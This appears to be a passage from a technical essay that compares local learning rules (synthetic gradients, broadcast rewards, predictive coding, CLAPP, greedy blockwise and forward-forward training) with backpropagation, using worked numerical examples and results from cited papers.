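A body cell's success can be measured by the number of its descendants. While the body controls division, cells that divide more usually do so because the body needs more of them. Tumour cells escape this control and pass on the mutations that let them do so. They therefore meet all of Lewontin's conditions during the animal's life, although their lineages normally end when the animal dies.

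Mitochondria have a longer future because they pass to the next generation. Lewontin describes a mutation called "red" in the fungus *Aspergillus*, which probably affects the mitochondria. When mutant and normal particles share a cell, the mutants increase and suppress the normal ones, but a fungus with only mutants dies. Selection within cells opposes selection between fungi, and the mixture becomes stable. Some plants show a milder conflict. Elmore explains that many plants that produce both pollen and eggs pass on mitochondria only through the eggs. Certain mitochondria supply too little energy for making pollen, so the plant makes more eggs instead and passes on more of those mitochondria.

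A transmissible cancer has the most complete independence of the six. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* describes these cancers as asexual parasites and notes that the cells of the dog tumour have not been part of their original dog's lineage, or of any dog, for about 10,000 years. In *De novo evolution of transmissible tumours in hydra* (2024), researchers studied small freshwater animals that sometimes develop tumours spontaneously. They selected for tumours that passed from parent to offspring, and one strain evolved transmissible tumours within five generations. These tumours depended on their hosts' reproduction, whereas the dog tumour moves between unrelated animals.

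Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, uses transmissible cancers to show that a new evolving population can begin inside an existing organism. Other new components, such as duplicated genes, remain parts. The extra copy of a gene may change how the cell works, but it is still inherited with the rest of the genome. Rainey distinguishes these cases by how reproduction and heredity are organised, not by whether a component once lived independently. So although no layer of a network ever lived alone, a layer could in principle gain its own fitness after training began, if something allowed it to spread separately from its network.

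A stop-gradient does not give the block below it independent fitness. The block's local loss only determines how its weights change, and engineers keep or copy the block along with the rest of its network. If an engineer deleted blocks with high local losses, the loss would also determine which blocks persisted. If the engineer then replaced them with copies of blocks with low local losses, those blocks would leave descendants, and a block could spread even if it harmed the network's final output.

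A weight that no update reaches lasts regardless of its value. Elmore suggests that circuits which resist change may "survive because they survive", and predicts more of them where backpropagation does not reach the whole model. If an engineer freezes a weight at 0.3, it will still be 0.3 at the end of training, even if another value would have been better for the network. It would have lasted just as long at 0.7 or −2. The weight persists only because of the engineer's decision, so no value is fitter than another.

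An inactive unit comes closer to having independent fitness, and it can arise in ordinary end-to-end training. Suppose a unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative, and its weights make that sum negative for every training example. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the loss, so their gradients are zero and plain gradient descent leaves them unchanged. The weights persist because of their own values, and may do so even when the network would do better with a working unit, unless changes in earlier layers make the unit active again. Over a long training run, inactive units could accumulate because they change less often than active ones.

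In a 2025 preprint of *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey discusses this kind of process using the biologist Doolittle's distinction between persistence and reproduction. Selection for persistence favours whatever lasts, but only reproduction lets a lineage build up improvements. An inactive unit doesn't make slightly different copies of itself that might be even better at staying inactive. Rainey places today's large language models, as whole systems, in a similar category of "persistence without descent", because developers update them and carry the changes forward, but the models do not reproduce independently.

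Not all biologists accept that selection needs reproduction. Prieto lists several authors who argue that traits can recur across generations without lineages of parents and offspring, for instance when the same pattern of interaction forms anew each time. On this view, a circuit that reappeared in every new training run might count as inherited. Under the standard used here, a part that affects its own survival at the expense of the whole has independent fitness even if it never leaves a copy, but selection can make it better at surviving only if it has copies that resemble it.

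## Rules that use local information but follow the common loss

A local rule uses only information available at the connection or layer it changes. This does not determine which objective the update serves. In *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Ororbia (2023) lists the cost function and the procedure that assigns credit as separate components of a learning system.

In the three-layer network, backpropagation gave layer 1 both information from the layers above and an objective in common with them. The stop-gradient and auxiliary head removed both. A learning rule can remove only the information, so that layer 1 still learns from the common loss but through a less accurate signal. Synthetic gradients, broadcast rewards and predictive coding all attempt this.

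### Synthetic gradients

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, attached a small network to a layer's output so that the layer could update without waiting for the backward pass. The small network uses the layer's activations to estimate the gradient that would arrive from above. They called the resulting connection between layers a decoupled neural interface.

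In the three-layer network, the true gradient for layer 1's activation was 1.5. Suppose the predictor is a single weight of 0.5. One update then goes as follows:

1. Layer 1 produces its activation, 2, and sends it to layer 2 and to the predictor.
2. The predictor returns 0.5 × 2 = 1.
3. Layer 1 updates at once. Its input is 1, so the estimated gradient for w₁ is also 1, and a step size of 0.01 lowers w₁ from 2 to 1.99. Backpropagation would have lowered it to 1.985.
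4. Layers 2 and 3 finish, and the true gradient of 1.5 arrives.
5. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce ½ × (estimate − 1.5)². The gradient for the predictor's weight is (1 − 1.5) × 2 = −1, so a step size of 0.1 raises the weight to 0.6. For an activation of 2, the predictor would now return 1.2.

If every layer has a predictor, the true gradient never reaches layer 1. Training takes the estimate from layer 2's predictor, passes it back through layer 2's weight, and uses the result to correct layer 1's predictor. Suppose layer 2's weight is 0.5 and its predictor returns 2 when the true gradient is 3. The target for layer 1's predictor is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Layer 1's predictor already returns 1, so it receives no correction, although the true gradient there is 1.5. Its error shrinks only after training has improved layer 2's predictor using the real loss at the output. Temporal-difference learning,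 a standard method in reinforcement learning, similarly corrects a prediction of future reward with a later prediction.

Learning remained stable in deep networks, although Jaderberg and colleagues had expected such errors to compound. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a six-layer network misclassified 1.8% of test images when trained with backpropagation and 4.3% when trained with a predictor between every pair of layers. When the predictors also received the correct label, the error was 1.6%. Blocking the gradients without replacing them gave an error of 21.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a four-layer convolutional network had an error of 15.7% with backpropagation, 19.5% with predictors and 16.4% with predictors that received the label.

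In tests with a single predictor, the estimated gradients were on average only slightly closer in direction to the true gradient than chance would give, yet the networks learned to classify the digits.

### Whether a wrong estimate is a conflict

If the predictor had returned −1 instead of 1, layer 1 would have raised w₁ and the final loss would have gone up. The auxiliary head in the earlier example had the same effect when its gradient was −0.5. But training moves the predictor's output towards the gradient of the final loss, while it only teaches the auxiliary head to make better predictions from layer 1's activation. Even a perfectly trained head could therefore keep pushing layer 1 in a direction that doesn't suit the layers above.

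Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces*, observe that the layers below a predictor minimise whatever loss its estimates imply. The predictor above estimates the gradient as 0.5*h*, where *h* is layer 1's activation. This implies a loss of 0.25*h*², which layer 1 could reduce by moving *h* to zero. If the predictor never changed, layer 1 would have its own objective. But training keeps adjusting the predictor, and with one more parameter it could learn 2.25*h* − 3, the exact gradient as long as the weights above layer 1 stay the same.

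Czarnecki and colleagues prove that training converges to a solution of the original problem if the error that the estimates introduce into the lower layers' gradients is always smaller than the true gradient by a fixed proportion. In the example, any estimate between 0 and 3 is off by less than 1.5 and so has the right sign. The condition becomes harder to meet late in training, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero and the error has to shrink with it.

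A gradient predictor that is too simple can make training stop in the wrong place. In one of their examples, a model outputs *ax* + *b* for the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the loss is the sum of the outputs' absolute values. The best answer is *a* = *b* = 0, with a loss of zero. The predictor can only return the same number for every input. At *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the true gradients for the four outputs are −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the best single number is their average, zero. The model then stops changing with a loss of 6. Stopping there doesn't reduce the predictor's own error, which would be the same at any other non-zero value of *a*, so this is a failure of credit assignment and not a conflict of interest.

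A stop-gradient normally keeps the predictor's error from changing the layers below. Czarnecki and colleagues tried removing it, so that the lower layers learned to make their gradients easier to predict as well as to reduce the loss. These goals can conflict, because a network could have very predictable gradients and still perform badly. In their experiments, though, the extra signal made learning much more stable, and on simple classification problems it was enough to train the lower layers without the estimated gradients. They suggest that if the gradient is easy to predict from a layer's activations, the correct answer probably is too. However, removing the stop-gradient means the layers again have to wait for an error signal.

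Synthetic gradients also changed how computation was distributed across layers. In a network with 20 hidden layers trained on MNIST by backpropagation, the activations after nine layers already had nearly the same structure as those in the final layer. With a predictor between every two adjacent layers, each layer made a small correction to the previous layer's output. Czarnecki and colleagues compare this to a multi-agent system looking for an equilibrium, although all the layers learned, directly or indirectly, from one loss.

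An estimated gradient is sometimes better than the exact one from backpropagation. The goal of training is to reduce the average loss over all examples, but backpropagation computes the gradient for only the current examples. Suppose that, for the same input, the three-layer network's target is 2 half the time and 4 the other half. Its output of 3 is already the best possible, but backpropagation still gives layer 1 a gradient of 1.5 or −1.5 each time, which keeps moving w₁ back and forth. A predictor that receives only the activation learns the average gradient, which is zero, so w₁ stays the same.

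*Is Backpropagation Optimal?* (Zhang, Tang and Koyejo, 2026) proves a general version of this. An ideal predictor estimates the average gradient more accurately than backpropagation if two conditions hold. The gradient must be uncertain, either because of randomness or because each unit receives input from only part of the layer below, and each unit's input must contain everything upstream that would help predict its average gradient. If only the second condition holds, no unbiased estimate beats backpropagation. Zhang and colleagues say this helps explain why synthetic gradients did worse in earlier tests, which mostly used fully connected networks and clean data, and why researchers gradually lost interest in them. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments with sparsely connected networks, synthetic gradients needed fewer samples than backpropagation when the gradient was uncertain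 enough.

### One reward for every unit

Units that pick their outputs at random and receive a broadcast reward can learn without gradients from other layers. The REINFORCE rule changes each weight by the product of the step size, the reward, and the derivative of the log-probability of the unit's chosen output with respect to that weight. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the average update lies along the gradient of the expected reward.

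This works because the probability of all the units' choices in one trial is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each unit's weights appear in only one term. A unit can therefore calculate the derivative of the whole sum with respect to its weights from its own input and output.

Kostas, Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Asynchronous Coagent Networks*, study reinforcement learning in networks of any number of units, where each unit treats all the others as part of its environment. They prove that if every unit follows an unbiased estimate of its own local gradient while the weights are held fixed, the network as a whole follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the total expected reward. Units can run at different speeds and form loops, but they can't share weights. They also mention Horde, an architecture whose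 independent learners work together without collectively following that gradient.

REINFORCE's drawback is that its gradient estimates are noisy. Suppose 100 units each output 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the number of ones. Raising one unit's probability of outputting 1 raises the expected reward at a rate of 1, so the gradient for that probability is 1. REINFORCE estimates it as 2 × the reward when the unit outputs 1, and −2 × the reward when it outputs 0. The reward averages 50.5 in the first case and 49.5 in the second, so the estimates average 101 and −99. Their mean is 1, the correct gradient, but a typical estimate is about 100 times too large and has the wrong sign half the time. Subtracting the average reward first is a standard remedy, but typical estimates are still about ten times too large.

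In *Coagent Networks*, Kostas and Jordan (2023) nevertheless trained a network without backpropagation to control a simulated four-legged robot. The results were reasonable but fell short of the state of the art. Chung reduced the noise by rewarding each hidden unit for growth in its own outgoing weights, so the units no longer share a common payoff.

Because the payoff is common, a unit whose output affects nothing receives as much reward as the others, but its updates average to zero.

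### Predictive coding

Predictive coding replaces the backward pass with a period of settling. Each layer's activations are used to predict the next layer's. During training, the output is held at its target, and the hidden activations shift until the sum of the squared prediction errors stops falling. Each weight then changes in proportion to the product of the prediction error at one end of the connection and the activation at the other.

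In the three-layer network with a target of 2, layer 1's activation settles at about 1.88 instead of 2, and layer 2's at about 0.69 instead of 1. The remaining prediction errors at layers 1, 2 and 3 are about −0.12, −0.24 and −0.08. Backpropagation's gradients for the same activations are 1.5, 3 and 1, so exchanges between neighbouring layers have reproduced these gradients, apart from the sign and a common factor of 12.25.

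The weight updates differ slightly from backpropagation's because settling has changed the activations. Without the common factor, they correspond to gradients of 1.5, 5.6 and 0.7 for w₁, w₂ and w₃, instead of 1.5, 6 and 1. The difference disappears as the output error approaches zero. In networks with several outputs, settling can also change the relative sizes of their errors, and the updates match backpropagation's closely only if the target pulls weakly on the output.

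All three weights still descend the same function, half the sum of the squared errors after settling. Here it equals the final loss divided by 1 + w₃² + w₂²w₃², so it is zero exactly where the final loss is zero. When the error is large, however, a single weight can change in a direction that increases the final loss. With a target of −1, for example, predictive coding raises w₃ slightly, although lowering it would reduce the final loss. The changes to w₁ and w₂ more than offset this increase.

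In larger networks, the results depend heavily on the task. In *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?*, Wu, Delrocq and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with labels and reached an accuracy of 71.9% with predictive coding and 72.4% with backpropagation. On a self-supervised loss, which does not use labels, they reached 45.6% with predictive coding and 65.7% with backpropagation, though they describe their implementation as naive. In *Closed-form feedback-free learning with forward projection*, O'Shea and Rajendran (2026) found a large gap even with labels. When networks had to detect heart attacks from electrocardiograms, predictive coding reached 64% and backpropagation 95%.

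### Separate losses that produce the same updates

Wu and colleagues took their self-supervised loss from a method called CLAPP, which Illing, Ventura and colleagues (2021) described in *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions*. CLAPP gives every layer its own loss and sends no error signals back within or between layers. Each layer scores a pair of activation vectors using a matrix of comparison weights. Its loss is low when two altered copies of the same image get a high score and two different images get a low one.

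Wu and colleagues prove that such separate losses can give exactly the same updates as a single loss on the last layer with backpropagation. Their theorem requires that:

- The network is linear, with no nonlinear function between layers.
- The incoming weight vectors of the units in each layer have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. All layers must then have the same number of units, and each layer can only rotate or reflect its input.
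- The loss is a convex, decreasing function of the score for matching pairs, and treats mismatched pairs the opposite way.
- The comparison matrix either makes the score a plain dot product or reaches its best value, under a penalty on its size, before the other weights change.

A rotation preserves dot products. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6, and after a quarter turn they become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), whose dot product is also 0.6. If the score is a dot product, the score and the loss are therefore the same in every layer. If the layers learn their comparison matrices, the best matrix for an early layer is the last layer's best matrix rotated back, which gives the same score. Each layer therefore has its own copy of the same loss.

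In a simulation with six linear layers of 128 units, the updates matched in every layer. When the researchers removed conditions, the match got worse, especially in the early layers. The theorem doesn't carry over to nonlinear networks, and the researchers could not extend it to networks that rescale each layer's activations, as forward-forward learning requires. An update can also leave the weight vectors no longer at right angles, so the layers may share an objective at one step but not the next. In Stencel's terms, the layers have a common interest by contingency.

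Wu and colleagues changed CLAPP to bring its updates closer to backpropagation's in practical networks. In a version they call CLAPP++, the comparison matrix varies with position in the image, as the backpropagated gradient does. Another change, direct feedback, compares each layer's activations with the last layer's instead of its own. They prove that direct feedback brings the updates closer to backpropagation's in linear networks whose layers get progressively narrower, if the loss is a linear function of the score. Direct feedback gives a layer more information from above but still no gradient.

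The researchers trained six-layer convolutional networks without labels, froze them, and trained a simple classifier on their activations. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 and two other sets of photographs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAPP++ without dependence on position | 73.21 | 75.10 | 28.18 |
| CLAPP++ | 80.51 | 78.66 | 36.63 |
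| CLAPP++ with direct feedback | 80.65 | 79.38 | 36.70 |
| CLAPP++ with both kinds of comparison | 81.18 | 79.62 | 37.78 |
| Backpropagation, same loss on the last layer | 80.49 | 80.36 | 37.55 |
| Backpropagation, InfoNCE loss | 80.69 | 81.97 | 36.78 |

InfoNCE is a widely used self-supervised loss. The best local version matched backpropagation on two of the datasets and was 0.7 to 2.4 points behind on STL-10. Wu and colleagues note that backpropagation would do better with a more modern architecture. They also found that the updates in early layers still differed noticeably from backpropagation's, so the similar accuracy doesn't mean the layers were following the same gradient. In these nonlinear networks, each layer still had its own objective, which agreed with the common one well enough to reach similar accuracy.

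### Applying the four questions

A unit that receives a broadcast reward has no measure of success of its own, and neither does a weight in a predictive coding network. A synthetic-gradient predictor has the error of its estimates, and a CLAPP layer has its local loss. A CLAPP layer can reduce its loss while the last layer's loss rises, except where the conditions for identical updates hold. A predictor's error can also fall while the network gets worse. For example, if all the units in the layer below became inactive, the gradient would no longer vary with that layer's input and would be easier to predict, but the network would have lost its information about the input.

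As with the block behind a stop-gradient, neither measure affects what persists or gets copied. That would change for the predictors if an engineer trained several copies of the network, each with its own predictors, and regularly replaced the least accurate predictors with copies of the most accurate. A predictor whose early estimates happened to make the units below it inactive could score well afterwards and spread to other copies of the network, along with whatever in its weights had produced those estimates. A stop-gradient would not prevent this, because it only blocks gradients and the engineer would be selecting on accuracy.

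## Layers and blocks trained on their own objectives

CLAPP's layers came close to matching backpropagation because their separate losses were largely aligned with the last layer's. Many local losses are less well aligned. An early layer can then lower its own loss by discarding information that later layers need, and it receives no error signal from above to correct this.

### Greedy blockwise training

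Greedy blockwise training splits a network into K blocks, F₁ to F_K, and gives each its own loss. If x is the input, hₖ is the output of block k and sg is a stop-gradient, the forward pass is:

- h₁ = F₁(x)
- hₖ = Fₖ(sg[hₖ₋₁]) for k = 2, …, K

Each block except the last has an auxiliary head gₖ and a local loss Lₖ = ℓ(gₖ(hₖ), y), which measures how far the head's prediction is from a target y. The last block's loss uses the network's output instead. Training minimises the sum of the losses, but because of the stop-gradients, the parameters of Fₖ and gₖ receive a gradient only from Lₖ. With K = 1, this is ordinary end-to-end training. Engineers can train all the blocks at once, or train one block, freeze it and move on to the next.

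Suppose a network has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the final target is x₁ + x₂. The first block can pass only one number to the second, and its local target is x₁. It can reduce its local loss to 0 by passing on x₁ alone. The second block then receives no information about x₂, so its best output is x₁, with a mean squared error of 1. End-to-end training would train the first block to pass on x₁ + x₂, and the final error would be 0.

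| Number the first block passes on | Local squared error | Final squared error |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | 0 |

Passing on the full sum raises the first block's local loss by 0.5, because the head's best guess for x₁ is then half the sum, which is off by (x₁ − x₂)/2. In the two-weight network, *b* could usually compensate for a bad value of *a*, but here the second block can't compensate for the first because x₂ never reaches it.

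The conflict depends on the first block passing on only one number. If it passes on two different mixtures of x₁ and x₂, the second block can recover both inputs. The local loss requires only that the head can combine the two numbers into x₁. Training from random weights will usually leave some x₂ in the mixtures, because removing it completely would not lower the local loss. The final error can then also reach zero. Weight decay would undo this over time by shrinking the weights that the head doesn't use.

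### Backward feature correction

Engineers usually give every block the final target, which would remove the conflict in this example. But a block can still learn the wrong thing if that target is too complicated for it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, study networks in which each layer squares its inputs, so that each additional layer doubles the highest power that the network can compute. One of their examples has this target:

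x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, a lower layer would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and the next layer would use that result to build the rest. But a lower layer limited to fourth powers will fit the whole target as closely as it can. The best fit might be (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, in which x₃ appears because the layer is fitting a term that the next layer should handle. If the lower layer is then frozen, the next layer has to build on the wrong features.

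Training both layers together removes the error. The upper layer gradually learns the complicated term, so the lower layer has only the simple part left to fit, and x₃ fades from the lower layer's features. In a similar example, the complicated term has a small weight α, and the lower layer's features start with an error of about α. Once the upper layer has learned from these imperfect features, the error falls to about α² (from about 0.1 to about 0.01 if α is 0.1), and it keeps shrinking as the two layers improve each other. Allen-Zhu and Li call this process backward feature correction.

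They prove that a variant of gradient descent learns certain targets of this kind with data and time that grow only polynomially with the number of inputs. The proof requires squaring layers, at least one connection that skips a layer, and targets in which each deeper layer contributes much less than the one before. They also prove that several simpler methods, including networks with only two layers, need far more data or time. They argue from the examples that layerwise training is unlikely to succeed, but they do not prove that it fails. *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019) similarly says that it might be very hard, or perhaps impossible, for a second layer to repair an error frozen into the first.

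Their experiments support the argument. They trained the first nine convolutional layers of a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then trained the upper layers with some or all of those nine frozen.

| Which of the first nine layers could still change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.8% |
| The last two | 72.3% |
| The last four | 76.2% |
| The last six | 78.6% |
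| The last eight | 79.9% |
| All nine | 79.3% |

The correction changed the direction of the weight vectors in the first nine layers only slightly. The average similarity between the vectors before and after it was 0.965, where 1 means the same direction. Yet freezing those layers lowered accuracy by 9.5 points.

In *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Lyu, Wu and Du (2025) compared each layer during end-to-end training with its final state and found that lower layers settled first. They concluded that end-to-end training is implicitly layerwise. Lower layers may well settle first, but Allen-Zhu and Li's results show that small later changes in those layers can matter a great deal.

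### Stronger auxiliary heads

Allen-Zhu and Li don't count a method as layerwise if it uses deep auxiliary heads, because a deep head can correct the layer below it much as the network's upper layers would.

Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, had already shown how much hidden layers in the heads improve accuracy. They trained networks one layer at a time on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and froze each layer before adding the next. The finished network reached an accuracy of 58.1% when the heads had no hidden layers, 65.7% with one and 69.7% with two. With the stronger heads, a standard 11-layer network called VGG-11 reached 67.6%, compared with 67.9% for end-to-end training. Layerwise training dates back to at least 1965, but earlier attempts had not matched end-to-end training on difficult tasks.

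They also tested how accurately a linear classifier could label CIFAR-10 images from each layer's output. With the simplest heads, accuracy rose fastest in the early layers but levelled off sooner. With deeper heads, it rose more slowly at first but ended higher. A head that can only use obvious features trains its layer to produce them quickly, even if other features would be more useful later.

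### Language models and representation myopia

In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) tested blockwise training on language models with about 125 million and 400 million parameters. They divided each model into one, two or four blocks of equal depth and trained all the blocks at once to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Each model was trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, or about 2.7 billion tokens for the smaller size and 7.5 billion for the larger.

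The loss here is the negative natural log of the probability the model gives to the correct token. With end-to-end training, it was 2.771 for the smaller model and 2.418 for the larger one. The table shows how much blockwise training added to the final block's loss.

| Auxiliary head | 125M, two blocks | 125M, four blocks | 400M, two blocks | 400M, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feed-forward network | 0.046 | 0.132 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
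| With an added Transformer layer | 0.028 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| Same, with the first head also predicting the token after next | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.062 |

A gap of 0.132 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 12% lower. The gap more than doubled from two blocks to four for every type of head. With four blocks, the gap was smaller in the larger model, but with two blocks this was true for only one of the three types of head. Each result comes from a single training run. Two runs with identical settings differed by about 0.0025, so most of the differences between heads are much larger than the noise, but some differences between model sizes are not.

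The first block did most of the prediction, whereas an end-to-end network spreads that work across its layers. With four blocks, the local losses were almost the same from the first block to the last. In the 125-million-parameter model, the first three layers and their head predicted the next token nearly as well as the full stack. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia. They note that the pattern is consistent with the first block learning features that help its own head but not later blocks, though it doesn't directly show that any information was lost.

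The stronger head lowered the losses of all the blocks and closed 22 to 41% of the gap, but the losses stayed close together. It also used more computation. With four blocks, the heads with Transformer layers increased training computation by 78% for the smaller model and 39% for the larger one. In the smaller model, such a head took more computation to train than the three-layer block it was attached to. The comparison matched the amount of text across methods but not the computation. However, the largest block of the 400-million-parameter model and its head needed about 16 GiB of memory, compared with 29 GiB for the whole model.

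Training the first head to also predict the token after next narrowed the gap further. Training every head this way gave worse results than predicting only the next token. Moon and colleagues suggest that predicting further ahead helps the first block keep information that many later layers can use. Near the output, the extra task competes with next-token prediction, and too few layers remain to use the information.

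Moon and colleagues trained the first of two blocks on a contrastive task, picking out its own future activations from a set of alternatives. At first, the alternatives came from other positions in the same text, so the block could succeed by encoding only its position. Its contrastive loss fell as low as 0.09, compared with 8.3 for guessing, but the model's final loss got stuck at about 7.25, while models with ordinary heads reached about 2.9.

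They then took the alternatives from the same position in other texts and added next-token prediction to the local loss. The block again identified the right answer without predicting anything about the future, this time by combining its position with a rough signature of the document. The final loss was 0.154 worse than with end-to-end training, a larger gap than the weakest ordinary head produced with four blocks.

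Gradient descent reduced the block's loss without producing useful features, because the loss was an imperfect measure of them.

### Letting blocks share a layer

Neighbouring blocks can overlap by sharing a layer. Moon and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Laskin and others in which the shared layer received the average of the two blocks' updates. In a language model with 6 million parameters, the best loss was 3.62 with backpropagation, 3.66 with overlapping blocks, 3.73 with two separate blocks and 3.76 when every layer trained separately. A shared layer has to work for both blocks, so it brings back part of the common objective.

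### Wide layers

In the example with x₁ and x₂, the local loss stopped being a problem when the first block could pass on two numbers. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) found a similar effect of width in real networks (*Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*).

They trained convolutional networks with four and eight layers on CIFAR-10 without labels, using the Barlow Twins loss, which rewards the network for producing similar features from two altered copies of an image and for making different features carry different information. In greedy training, they trained each layer, froze it and discarded its head before training the next. They then classified each test image according to the most similar training images.

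Greedy training did clearly worse than end-to-end training in narrow networks. The difference nearly disappeared when four-layer networks were 16 times wider, and at 32 times the original width, greedy training did better in all three runs. Making eight-layer networks 16 times wider raised greedy accuracy by 12 points and end-to-end accuracy by only 0.07 points, but greedy training was still slightly behind.

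The reversal came partly from end-to-end accuracy falling as training continued. In one run with the widest four-layer network, end-to-end accuracy peaked at 77.4% after 260 passes through the data and fell to 75.4% by 1,000. The greedy network reached 78.3% and stayed near that level. If each run had been stopped at its best point, greedy training would have been only slightly ahead.

The end-to-end networks still reached a lower Barlow Twins loss but did worse on classification, which the loss represents imperfectly. Mansur and Zylberberg suggest that freezing the early layers may protect features that separate the classes, while long end-to-end training alters them. The advantage depended on the loss. With a different self-supervised loss, the gap also shrank as the networks got wider, but end-to-end training was still slightly ahead at the largest width.

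These networks are shallow and small by current standards, and none of the experiments used labels. The results show that width can reduce the performance lost to local training, but not that it can do so in deep networks. Moon and colleagues' larger model had both more and wider layers, so its smaller gap at four blocks can't be attributed to width alone.

Researchers disagree about whether a block should be encouraged to keep extra information. InfoPro adds a reconstruction task to each local loss so that blocks preserve more of the input. Lyu and colleagues instead penalise the amount of information in each layer's output, because they think earlier local methods keep too much that is irrelevant to the task. They report results comparable to end-to-end training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the example with a local target of x₁, this penalty would encourage even a wide first block to discard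 x₂. If the local target were x₁ + x₂, discarding everything except that sum would do no harm. The safer choice therefore depends on how well the local target covers what later blocks will need.

### The forward-forward algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton introduced the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass, and each layer learns to tell positive data from negative data. *Reshaping the Forward-Forward Algorithm with a Similarity-Based Objective* (2025) describes the usual procedure for classification, in which positive data are inputs with the correct label attached and negative data are inputs with a wrong label attached.

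Each layer calculates a number called its goodness, usually the sum of its squared activations. It should be above a threshold θ for positive data and below it for negative data. As *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* explains, the layer's estimate of the probability that an input is positive is σ(G − θ), where G is the goodness and σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for an input z. The layer's loss is

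L = −log σ(G⁺ − θ) − log σ(θ − G⁻),

where G⁺ and G⁻ are the goodness for a positive and a negative example.

Suppose a layer has two units and a threshold of 4. An image with the correct label produces activations of 1 and 2, so the goodness is 1² + 2² = 5. The layer gives the image a probability of σ(5 − 4), or about 0.73, of being positive, which adds 0.31 to the loss. The same image with a wrong label produces activations of 1 and 1, a goodness of 2 and a probability of about 0.12, which adds 0.13.

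The layer then adjusts its weights to reduce the total. For the positive example, each weight changes in proportion to 2 × (1 − 0.73) × the unit's activation × the input to the weight. For the negative example, it changes in proportion to −2 × 0.12 × activation × input. Each weight's update depends only on the activity at the two ends of its connection and on the goodness, which all the units in the layer share.

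The layer scales its activation vector to a standard length before passing it on, so (1, 2) and (1, 1) become about (0.45, 0.89) and (0.71, 0.71). Otherwise, the next layer could tell positive from negative data by the length of the vector alone, without learning anything new. To classify an image after training, the network tries each label in turn and chooses the one with the highest total goodness across the layers.

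Forward-Forward struggles on harder tasks. *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) notes that researchers have produced many variants by changing the objective and testing the result. It instead examines which number a layer should compute to decide from its own activations whether an input is positive. Many recent versions drop negative data and train a small classifier on each layer's goodness, which makes them similar to greedy training with auxiliary heads.

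Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, report that such methods were about 5 points behind backpropagation on CIFAR-100 but about 28 points behind on ImageNet-100, a harder set of larger photographs. They attribute this partly to the usual goodness, which adds up each feature separately and ignores which features occur together. They also note that one block's output may be a poor input for the next, which then has to use some of its capacity to adapt. Their version measures combinations of features and adds a small correction at some boundaries between blocks. The block above trains the correction, so the block below never has to change. This version reached 73.0% on ImageNet-100. Letting gradients travel through groups of four layers raised this to 84.0%, within 3.6 points of backpropagation, and used 48% less peak memory.

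*Advancing the forward-forward algorithm towards high-performance deep local learning* (2026) also tries to reduce the information lost to greedy updates by coordinating local updates across layers.

Some versions add up goodness across blocks, which can leave a later block with little to learn. Suppose earlier blocks have already raised an image's total goodness to 8 above the threshold. A new block's loss is then almost zero whatever it does, and the factor (1 − p) that scales its updates is about 0.0003. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) calls this free-riding and concludes that it is real and repairable but not the main influence on accuracy.

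### What the theory proves

In *The Price of Locality*, Wu and colleagues try to explain why forward-forward networks perform worse than networks trained with backpropagation. Their theory covers networks in which each layer adds a small change to the previous layer's output.

Wu and colleagues first consider a single layer that learns while the others stay frozen. At each step, the layer closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its current loss and the lowest loss nearby. If that fraction were 1%, the gap would halve about every 69 steps. The proof assumes that activations stay bounded, that the goodness changes smoothly, that the threshold follows a set schedule, and that different training examples initially push the weights in sufficiently different directions. The last condition is likely to hold in very wide networks. The result also applies only while the weights stay close to their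 starting values, and Wu and colleagues do not show that the weights stay close over long training.

When all the layers learn at once, each layer's update changes the next layer's input, so a layer may be adapting to activations that the previous layer no longer produces. For this case, Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average gap between the layers' losses and their minimums. The bound has one term that shrinks steadily during training and another that does not. The second term grows exponentially with how strongly the blocks respond to changes in their input.

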